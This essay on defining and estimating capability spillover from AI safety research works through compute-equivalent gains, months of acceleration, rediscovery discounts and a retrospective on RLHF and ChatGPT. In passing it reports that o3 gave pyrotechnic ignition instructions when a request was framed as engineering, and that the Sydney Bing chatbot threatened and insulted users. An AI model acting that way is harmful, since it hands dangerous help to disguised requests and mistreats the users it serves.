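# Defining and measuring capability spillover from AI safety research

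## What capability spillover is and what a measure of it must specify

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse, through accidents or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some of this research also makes the systems more capable, speeds up their development or makes them easier to sell. Capability spillover is the gain in AI capability, or in the speed of AI development, that safety research causes as a side effect. Funders have to consider it when they choose projects, as do governments deciding whether to share safety research with a rival state.

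A training method used in OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the effect on a small scale. Developers had mostly trained language models to refuse harmful requests outright, which works badly when a request could be innocent. OpenAI's earlier o3 gave full technical instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a replacement that scores the model's answer and gives less weight to the user's apparent intent. Each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the training reward is their product, *h* × *s*. Detailed instructions for a weapon get no reward, however useful, because *s* is zero. A bare refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so the model gets more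 reward by offering whatever general or partial help the safety policy allows.

The OpenAI team trained two models that were meant to differ only in the kind of safety training, and graded both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model with the new training was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on plainly benign or malicious ones, and more helpful. The extra helpfulness is spillover, at least in a broad sense. The graders scored helpfulness only on answers to these prompts that passed the safety check, so the test doesn't show whether the model also got better at mathematics or programming.

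### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, introduced the term "capabilities externalities" for this side effect (an x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). They compare three hypothetical models on a chart with a safety metric on one axis and general capability on the other. Model B scores better than model A on the safety metric and is no more capable, while model C scores better than A on both. C's effect on overall safety is less clear than B's because a more capable model can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

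Their examples show how easily a safety goal turns into model C. Training a model on human preferences rewards intelligence as well as human values, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and honesty, and accuracy is a capability. Anomaly detection, the flagging of unusual inputs, is easier to separate from capabilities. Image classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

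Hendrycks and Mazeika advised measuring both the safety metric and some correlate of general capability for every method, and aiming for a better balance between the two. This aim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an AI safety textbook, gives much the same advice.

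Economists use "spillover" differently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses it for the benefits of safety research that reach firms that did not pay for it. These benefits are a reason to suspect that the market supplies too little safety research, whereas capability spillover may be a reason to hold some of it back.

The main argument that faster progress is harmful is that it leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. If development runs twice as fast, AI systems at each level of capability have half as long to contribute to safety research before better ones replace them, so less safety work has been done when each new level arrives. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) complicates this argument with an economic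 model of an AI lab, in which some risk accrues every month that a dangerous model is in use and some accrues with each step up in capability, however slowly the lab takes it. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also prolongs exposure to the monthly risk. The harm a spillover does must therefore be estimated separately from its size.

### A difference between two worlds

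Spillover is a causal quantity. Let C(t) stand for AI capability at time t, and E for an expected value. Then:

Spillover at t = E[C(t) if the research is done and released] − E[C(t) if it is not done]

The definition uses expectations because nobody observes both worlds. A positive result is a gain in capability, and a negative one is an alignment tax, meaning capability lost by making a model safer. In experiments on language-model agents, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across training set-ups, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once only moved the model to another point on that line. Safe-completion training had the opposite result, so the sign must be determined case by case.

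The words "and released" also matter because a lab can do the research and keep it private. This does not help competitors, but it may still affect the capabilities of the lab's own models. Evaluating a decision to publish therefore requires a separate comparison between a world where the result is public and one where only the lab has it.

To calculate a number from the formula, its user must specify four things: whose capability C measures, which capability it measures, what would happen in the world without the research, and the date t. C can measure the capability of the world frontier, meaning the most capable systems existing at the time, or that of one particular recipient of the research.

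A measure of spillover must specify which capabilities it counts. Hendrycks and Mazeika had general capability in mind, roughly a model's accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. Someone worried about weapons would count only dangerous capabilities, and an investor would count whatever helps sell the product. One kind can increase without the others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully could raise that risk without scoring higher on general tests. Methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model are another example. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing such abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more of them could be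 sensitive to share.

The choice of alternative can determine whether a safety method appears to raise or lower capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Yuan and colleagues instead compared their method, safe-completion training, with refusal training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60 for usefulness with no safety training, 50 after refusal training and 57 after safe-completion training. Safe-completion training then lowers the score by 3 points compared with no safety training, but raises it by 7 compared with refusal training. If the developer would never have released a model without safety training, the 7-point gain is the better guide to the method's actual effect.

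A full account of the alternative also includes what people would have done. The researchers would have worked on something else, perhaps capabilities, and another group might have found the same result later, so the estimated gain depends on the date chosen. If another group would have found it 18 months later, the estimate can include the whole gain at month 12 and none of it at month 24, unless the head start has by then led to something lasting, such as a larger data centre or a further discovery.

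Policy proposals already use figures of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sketches a rule under which AI companies would devote at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Its estimate of how much the rule would slow progress uses an unmeasured assumption that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. This counts a fifth of the safety compute as capabilities compute and doubles the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%.

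Gan's model suggests how valuable a better estimate of spillover could be. In the model, a regulator must decide how to divide compute before knowing how safety research works, and judges each rule by how far it could fall short of the best choice made with that knowledge. In one version, the worst shortfall is 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe probability. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate this shortfall, while learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it. Spillover helps this regulator because moving compute into safety work that also advances capability delays progress less and hurts customers less, so the regulator can move more compute into it. These results depend on an invented scenario and on free, perfect information, but they suggest that spillover can matter more to a policy than the productivity of the safety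 research.

### Three routes from safety work to capability

Spillover is most direct when applying a safety method itself makes the model better at its tasks. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite it in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as a safety technique that also improves performance. In principle, anyone who can train the model with and without the method can test for this gain.

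Spillover through knowledge is harder to trace. A study of how a network works internally may suggest a better architecture to someone with no interest in safety, and software written for safety experiments can often be used for other experiments. Bucknall and colleagues raise this possibility for shared research infrastructure, but add that the extra contribution may be minimal because so much infrastructure already exists. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives a more general reason to expect such transfers: "Alignment bottlenecks are also capabilities bottlenecks". Testing the safety researchers' own model would miss these gains because they appear in other people's models, perhaps years later.

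Safety work can also increase capabilities through revenue. Companies hesitate to deploy a model that states falsehoods with confidence or fails unpredictably. A safety method that fixes the fault opens a market, the revenue buys chips and staff, and later models are more capable as a result, even if the method did nothing for the first model's test scores. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Those who want safety work to avoid spillover tend to grant that safer systems are easier to deploy, but they consider the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Their critics answer that unreliability is a major obstacle to many applications, so work on honesty or robustness could be very valuable commercially. Safe-completion training probably fits best in this category, since its demonstrated benefit was a better experience for users with awkward questions.

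### Raising the frontier and helping a rival catch up

Bucknall and colleagues list two separate risks for a state considering joint safety research with a rival. The work could advance the global frontier of potentially harmful capabilities, or it could improve the rival's position relative to the leader's. To see how far these risks can diverge, suppose the leader's best system scores 100 on some capability index and the rival's scores 80.

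| What happens | Leader | Rival | Change in frontier | Change in leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt a new method | 105 | 85 | +5 | 0 |
| The leader shares a method it already uses | 100 | 90 | 0 | −10 |
| The leader keeps a new method to itself | 105 | 80 | +5 | +5 |

Someone who fears that capability is outrunning safety will object to the new method whether or not the leader shares it, but may not mind much if the leader shares an old one. A defence ministry in the leading state would probably rank these cases in the opposite order. A single spillover figure cannot serve both readers, and averaging the last two columns would be misleading because it would count a gain in the lead as a harm.

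The relative loss can be large even when the frontier does not move. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* observes that the United States would give up much of its lead under a proposal for it and China to open all their AI research to each other, although another large part of that lead lies in computing power. This is the extreme case because the proposal covers capabilities research as well as safety research.

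The two quantities also don't stay separate for long. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. By the same reasoning, a gain that a leading lab keeps secret may reach its rivals after a delay. An estimate of relative gain must therefore account for who will get the research and what they will do with it, which is also the central point of *Safety isn’t safety without a social model*.

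### Avoid spillover, or weigh it against the safety gained

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers improve safety relative to capability, and that more cautious researchers avoid raising general capability at all.

They argue for caution first because plenty of people already work on capabilities, and plenty of important safety problems can be studied without new ones. Where a safety problem does require a stronger model, safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that far more resources go into finding reasons to advance capabilities than into checking those reasons, so claims that capabilities work is necessary for alignment should meet a higher standard of proof. The same standard should apply to the familiar claim that a given advance would have happened soon anyway. A firm rule also leaves less room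 for wishful estimates by people whose employers profit from the capability.

Critics of the rule reply that it would discard too much. Useful safety work often fixes faults that bother users today, which almost by definition makes the product better. Refusing all such work would rule out RLHF and much robustness research, in exchange for delays the critics expect to be small. The loss would also be more than proportional to the number of topics given up, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get less from each additional project.

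Suppose one project yields ten units of safety and one unit of faster capability, while another yields one unit of safety and no spillover. The strict rule favors the second project. So does a literal safety-to-capability ratio, since the ratio is infinite for any project with zero spillover. But if one unit of acceleration cancels X units of safety progress, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. Much of the dispute is about the value of X, which people can disagree on even when they agree on the measured spillover.

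The strict rule is also hard to reconcile with another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommendations, that researchers should reduce the capability lost to safety features so that developers will adopt them. Success at this makes safe models more capable than earlier safe models, as safe-completion training did by replacing refusals with usable answers. Without a stated baseline, the rule could forbid work that its proponents want.

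*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes combining the two standards in a fund that pays only for projects whose leakage into capabilities falls below a fixed ceiling. The highest tolerable ceiling rises with the safety gained per unit of leakage and falls as the gap between safety and capability widens. A grant officer would apply a simple limit, because safety would already have been weighed against leakage when the limit was set. The weak point is measurement. The proposal uses a project's correlation with general capability as a proxy for leakage, but a correlation doesn't express leakage as an amount of capability or a number of months.

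Weighing spillover against the safety gain seems a better standard than a strict rule against spillover, since hardly anyone would turn down a large gain in safety to avoid speeding up AI capabilities by a day. But weighing is much harder to apply, because a funder has to measure both in units that can be compared, whereas the strict rule requires only a judgement that spillover is close to zero.

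## Months of counterfactual acceleration: how the estimate is built

Time is a convenient unit for comparing a gain in capability with a gain in safety. If we plot AI capability against date for a world with the research and a world without it, the vertical distance between the curves at a given date is the spillover, and the horizontal distance at a given level of capability is the counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much sooner the world with the research reaches that level. If a project brings a dangerous level of capability forward by a week, a funder can ask whether its safety results are worth more than a week of everyone else's safety research.

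The horizontal distance also depends less on how people score capability. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis changes both curves in the same way, so each still reaches a given model's level on the same date. Estimating this distance means sizing the gain, dividing it by the current rate of progress, and discounting the result for the chance that someone else would have found the same thing.

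### Turning a gain into months

Researchers often measure how much a method improves a model in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. If a method improves a model as much as using 1.5 times the training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 1.5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the method multiplies effective compute by 1.5.

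Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *r* each year. Over *m* months it grows by *r*^(*m*/12). A method with a compute-equivalent gain *g* is therefore worth *m* months of ordinary progress when *r*^(*m*/12) = *g*, which gives:

months = 12 × ln(*g*) / ln(*r*)

The formula doesn't require knowing how much capability a doubling of effective compute adds, because that relationship applies equally to the gain and to ordinary progress. It assumes that every frontier developer adopts the method at once, that *r* stays constant, and that *g* is as large in frontier models as in the models used to measure it.

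The research organisation Epoch AI estimates on its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. If algorithms also become 3× as efficient each year, *r* is 5 × 3 = 15 and a gain of 1.5 equals 12 × 0.405 / 2.708 = 1.8 months. If algorithms improve 6× a year, *r* is 30 and the same gain equals 1.4 months. Compute growth is fairly well measured compared with algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended using 4–5× a year, and 4× would lengthen the 1.8 months only to 2.0.

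A capability index can convert an improvement into months without an estimate of compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so one point equals 12/15 = 0.8 months of progress. The rate on the November dashboard is 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which makes a point equal to nearly 0.9 months. The same improvement saves less time when the field is moving faster. Before April 2024, the index rose by only about 8 points a year, so a point equaled 1.5 months.

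With *r* at 15, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 equals 15% of a year's progress, or about 2.1 points on the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take people. At that rate, 2.1 points would lengthen the time horizon by about a third.

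A gain of this size is too small to identify from the index afterwards. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress in simulated data within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also found an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A one-off shift of two months would be harder to spot, and the index could not show which project had caused it.

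### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of algorithmic progress whose error bars run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Two of these, from Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill and colleagues (2025), have central values of 3×. The essay's own best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

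This uncertainty comes from how *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reaches its estimate of 6×. The paper compares models of different sizes trained with the same recipe to measure how much capability extra compute adds. It then credits algorithms with any improvement that compute cannot explain. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. The estimated rate of algorithmic improvement was 4× a year using Llama 2 and 20× a year using Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because extra compute added less capability in that family, which leaves more of the industry's progress for algorithms to explain.

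The estimates also measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. A commenter on it thinks 60× is too high even for catching up, but that 3× is too low. Part of this progress comes from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without advancing the frontier, so a rate that includes it overstates how fast the frontier is moving.

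Lower figures are also common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, which means it falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. Most estimates, high or low, capture little of the progress in post-training, the stage after the main training run, because developers publish too little about the compute they use there. This omission makes spillover harder to estimate, since RLHF and safe-completion training are both part of post-training.

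The table shows what these rates do to the value of a 1.5× gain if training compute grows 5× a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | *r* | Months for *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest error bar collected by Epoch AI | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues; Whitfill and colleagues | 15 | 1.8 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 30 | 1.4 |
| 10× | Best guess of Epoch AI | 50 | 1.2 |
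| 60× | MIRI, for catching up | 300 | 0.9 |
| 300× | Highest error bar collected by Epoch AI | 1,500 | 0.7 |

The highest rate is more than 270 times the lowest, but the resulting months differ only by a factor of about four because the formula uses logarithms. An error in *g* can change the estimate more. With *r* at 15, a gain of 1.1 gives 0.4 months and a gain of 3 gives 4.9. Measuring the improvement in index points avoids the dispute over algorithms, because the calculation then needs only the index's own rate.

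### Measuring a compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C* and without the method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute and with the method.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the method would need to match that second score.
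4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In each case the developer must have spent the training compute as efficiently as possible. Otherwise, the gain attributed to the method may come from correcting a poor choice of model size.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. On a set of mathematical word problems, for instance, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) made 100 attempts at each problem, and a second model picked the best one. This did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from picking answers this way was more than 26-fold.

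For other methods, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. One method trains the model that picks the answers on people's judgements of every step of a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer is right. About 200 times more compute had raised the score on a maths benchmark by 20 percentage points, from 52% to 72%. Judging every step raised it by about 8 points, so the compute-equivalent gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

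With *r* at 15, a gain of 8 converts to nine months. Those nine months apply only to the single maths benchmark on which the gain was measured, whereas extra training compute improves a model at most tasks. The choice of benchmark can change the answer by far more than any dispute about *r*. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers gave a gain of 1,700 on one maths benchmark and 5 on another, and they consider some of these figures implausibly high. For InstructGPT, an early use of RLHF, they found a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many language benchmarks.

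An estimate of spillover into general capability needs a broad set of tests, but combining them into a single index can hide a narrow gain that matters. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get low scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index despite being very capable in their own field. A method that improved only programming might therefore barely move the index, even though better programming could speed up AI research.

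The compute-equivalent gain also excludes the cost of running the model. Generating and checking 100 attempts costs about 200 times as much as producing one answer. A developer serving millions of users would probably reserve such a method for difficult questions, so most users would benefit less than the gain suggests.

### Why small-scale gains may not carry over

A research group without a frontier lab's budget can measure a gain only on small models, and the gain may differ in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements gave a gain of less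 than 2×, and these gains did not seem to depend on scale.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured in logarithms, to the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes became more valuable with scale.

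However, their experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of compute. Innovations can also become less useful with scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

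Theory can sometimes predict a method's effect at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports tests on a version of GPT-2 cut down to about 165 million parameters, and distinguishes innovations that need large models from those, like layer normalisation, that help at every size. It places multi-query attention, which makes a model cheaper to run, among the innovations that need scale. A commenter on the report objects that small models may have benefited too, at a time when few people cared about running costs, and that anyone could have calculated the large-scale benefit from first principles. Such a calculation may work for a method that saves a known amount of memory or arithmetic, but it is less help with a method that changes what a model learns.

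If the gain changes with scale, the two capability curves are no longer parallel, and the estimate must use the gain at the scale of the threshold. With training compute growing 5× a year, a frontier model two years from now would use 25 times as much as one today. A method that gives a 1.5× gain in today's frontier models could give a much larger gain or none by then.

Gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, the total gain was 7.9×, not the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual gains. With *r* at 15, that is 9 months of acceleration instead of 14. For the same reason, a funder who adds up separate estimates for many projects is likely to overstate their joint effect.

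### Discounting for independent discovery

The 1.8 months in the worked example compares the research with a world in which nobody else ever finds the result. Usually somebody would. The independent-discovery lag is the time until they do, and the simplest way to include it is to assume that the chance of discovery is the same every month. The lag then follows an exponential distribution, and the expected shift at a threshold *T* months away is:

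expected shift = original shift × e^(−*T*/*L*)

where *L* is the average lag. If *L* is 6 months and the threshold is 12 months away, the chance that nobody else has found the result by then is e^(−2), or 13.5%. The shift falls from 1.8 months to about 0.24 months, or 7 days.

The answer is very sensitive to both numbers, as the table shows for the same 1.8-month gain.

| Average lag | Threshold in 6 months | Threshold in 12 months | Threshold in 36 months |
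|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 days | 1 day | under a minute |
| 6 months | 20 days | 7 days | 3 hours |
| 12 months | 33 days | 20 days | 3 days |
| 24 months | 43 days | 33 days | 12 days |

Evidence for any particular lag is thin. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal for a research project on this question, says that the best argument for not worrying about spillover is that someone else will probably do the work within about six months. Its author had repeatedly dropped capabilities projects and then seen other people do them. But the author knew of no systematic study of the question, and said the belief could be motivated reasoning by people who want to continue their research. Personal experience of this kind is also selective, because it is easier to notice when another group publishes an idea than when nobody pursues it.

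The assumption of a constant chance matters most for distant thresholds. Suppose 80% of results have an average lag of one month and the other 20% average 26 months. The overall average is still 6 months, and the expected shift at 12 months barely changes. At 36 months, however, the shift is almost 3 days instead of 3 hours, because nearly all of the remaining effect comes from results that others overlook. An unfashionable safety idea could therefore cause more lasting acceleration than an obvious one with a much larger immediate gain.

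The calculation also assumes that the other group's discovery spreads instantly and erases the whole difference between the two worlds. It leaves out cases where the other group makes the discovery in the last few weeks before the threshold and closes only part of the gap. Including them raises the estimate from 7 days to about 9.

The estimate may need a larger correction when people build on the result. Suppose a follow-up discovery, also worth 1.8 months, always arrives six months after the original. With the research, the follow-up arrives at month 6, but without it, the follow-up arrives by month 12 only if someone finds the original result within the first six months. There is a 37% chance that nobody does, so the follow-up adds 0.66 months to the expected shift, raising it to 0.9 months, or about four weeks.

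Progress can also compound if the new method speeds up AI research. Suppose it makes research 5% faster until someone else finds it. Over the coming year, the expected head start is 5.2 months, so the extra speed saves about 8 days. Rediscovery stops the saving from growing but doesn't erase it. Revenue could have a similar lasting effect if it pays for more chips. None of these figures has been measured, but they suggest that the simple discount is a reasonable estimate for a self-contained improvement and probably too low for a result that opens up a new line of work.

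### The version for one recipient

A state deciding whether to share a result with a rival needs the months that this rival would gain, even if the frontier doesn't move. The same calculation works with the rival's own numbers and two further terms:

recipient's gain = chance the result is new to it × share it can absorb × 12 × ln(*g*) / ln(*r*) × e^(−*T*/*L*)

Here *r* is the growth of the rival's effective compute, *L* is the average time until it would get the result some other way, and *T* is the time since sharing. Besides making the discovery itself, the rival could read a third party's paper, hire someone who knows the method, or steal it, and each of these possibilities shortens *L*.

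Suppose a method is worth 1.8 months, there is a 60% chance that it is new to the rival, and the rival could absorb half of the gain. The expected gain is then 0.54 months, or about 16 days, at first. If the rival would otherwise have obtained the method after six months on average, the expected gain falls to about 10 days after three months and 2 days after a year. These inputs are invented, and estimating the real ones would require knowledge of the rival's unpublished work.

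The invented method would at first close about an eighth of a four-month gap, and the existing gap is a little over four months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores 157.3 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had exceeded that score in early March. Kimi K3's 90% interval is compatible with a gap of roughly three to seven months. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. This could make the gap look too small.

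How much a rival can absorb depends partly on its compute. A method that works best in very large models would be less useful to a developer with smaller training runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*. But a rival that is progressing slowly also needs longer to make the same gain unaided, so absorbing it saves more time. If the rival's effective compute grew 7.5× a year instead of 15×, a fully absorbed 1.5× gain would save it 2.4 months instead of 1.8.

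Past cases of one company catching up with another give only rough evidence about *L*. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, between o1-preview's 135.8 and the full o1's 142.7. But DeepSeek could already see from OpenAI's release that reasoning models worked, and might have taken longer without it. The four months may therefore understate what the lag would have been if OpenAI had never done the work.

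Even a result that the rival would have found next month can save it money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that knowledge spillover from frontier labs lets labs with less compute keep up without paying the large research costs of finding the innovations themselves. A rival that receives a result for free can use the compute it saved for other experiments, and the discount for independent discovery leaves out this benefit.

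## How much did RLHF speed up AI? A retrospective estimate

The information needed to estimate how much a piece of research sped up AI should be easier to find several years later, and RLHF is a good test of this. Its developers intended it as safety research and have described how it came about, and it was used in ChatGPT, the product that brought large language models to the public. Yet Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, and Oliver Habryka, one of its critics, have given estimates ranging from a few days to almost four months, partly because they were not estimating the same thing.

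### From a 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, partly because more ambitious safety proposals relied on the same ingredients. One such proposal was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He first planned to use simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The resulting 2017 paper succeeded beyond his expectations.

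A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI hoping to move beyond RLHF to a method called debate, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the work to apply it there, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

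OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. If OpenAI's own staff could be wrong by a factor of ten about a finished product, probably nobody in 2017 predicted RLHF's commercial effect.

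### A few days or a few months

In an early 2023 essay defending the research, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, and that somebody else would have developed it by the time it became important. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be a small part of the total unless the details of a case show otherwise.

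In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models in 2017–2020 made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He thought the work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two estimates are consistent if the head start neither grew nor shrank after 2020, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

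In a comment on the essay, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of that success to RLHF, and later specified that he meant at least half.

Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too high and asked how much Habryka thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka estimated $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that he could probably accept the $10 billion under such a broad definition, since it raised the total by only 2–5%. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT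 would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the extra money shortened timelines three to five times as much per dollar as the average AI investment, because more of it went to companies trying to build general intelligence. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| What the estimate removes from history | Who made it | Acceleration |
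|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment lasting one year | Christiano | Under 1 week |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

As a rough check, if progress were proportional to investment, investing an extra 2–5% for one year would save 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano's figure of less than a week therefore implies diminishing returns. Multiplying the proportional estimate by Habryka's factor of three to five gives 3 to 13 weeks, so the rest of his range depends on the effects of a race, which are harder to measure.

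None of the rows isolates the effect of RLHF. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only one person's contribution and includes language-model work other than RLHF. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks covers all of ChatGPT, and crediting half of that to RLHF leaves at least 4–8 weeks. The two estimates still differ by about a factor of ten.

The figure for total investment is also doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that $50 billion of spending at a single technology company would pay for about 55,000 new staff, if each cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment. He thought $50 billion was closer to the combined figure for all the major companies. If $50 billion were the total, Habryka's $10 billion would be 20% of a year's investment, or about ten weeks under the proportional rule. But one product is less likely to have added a fifth to the whole industry's spending than a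 fiftieth.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. For text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, it trained a separate reward model to predict human ratings, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

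This modest improvement is evidence against a large effect from the reinforcement learning step, at least on ordinary tasks. It is weaker evidence about human feedback in general, because some of the answers text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate had also been chosen using human ratings. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, in which case reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the improvement.

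Average performance also doesn't measure how a chatbot behaves when users try to make it misbehave, which companies care about a great deal. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers finer control over this than imitation could. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users under the name Sydney in early 2023. Relying on an outside writer's guess, he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially unviable.

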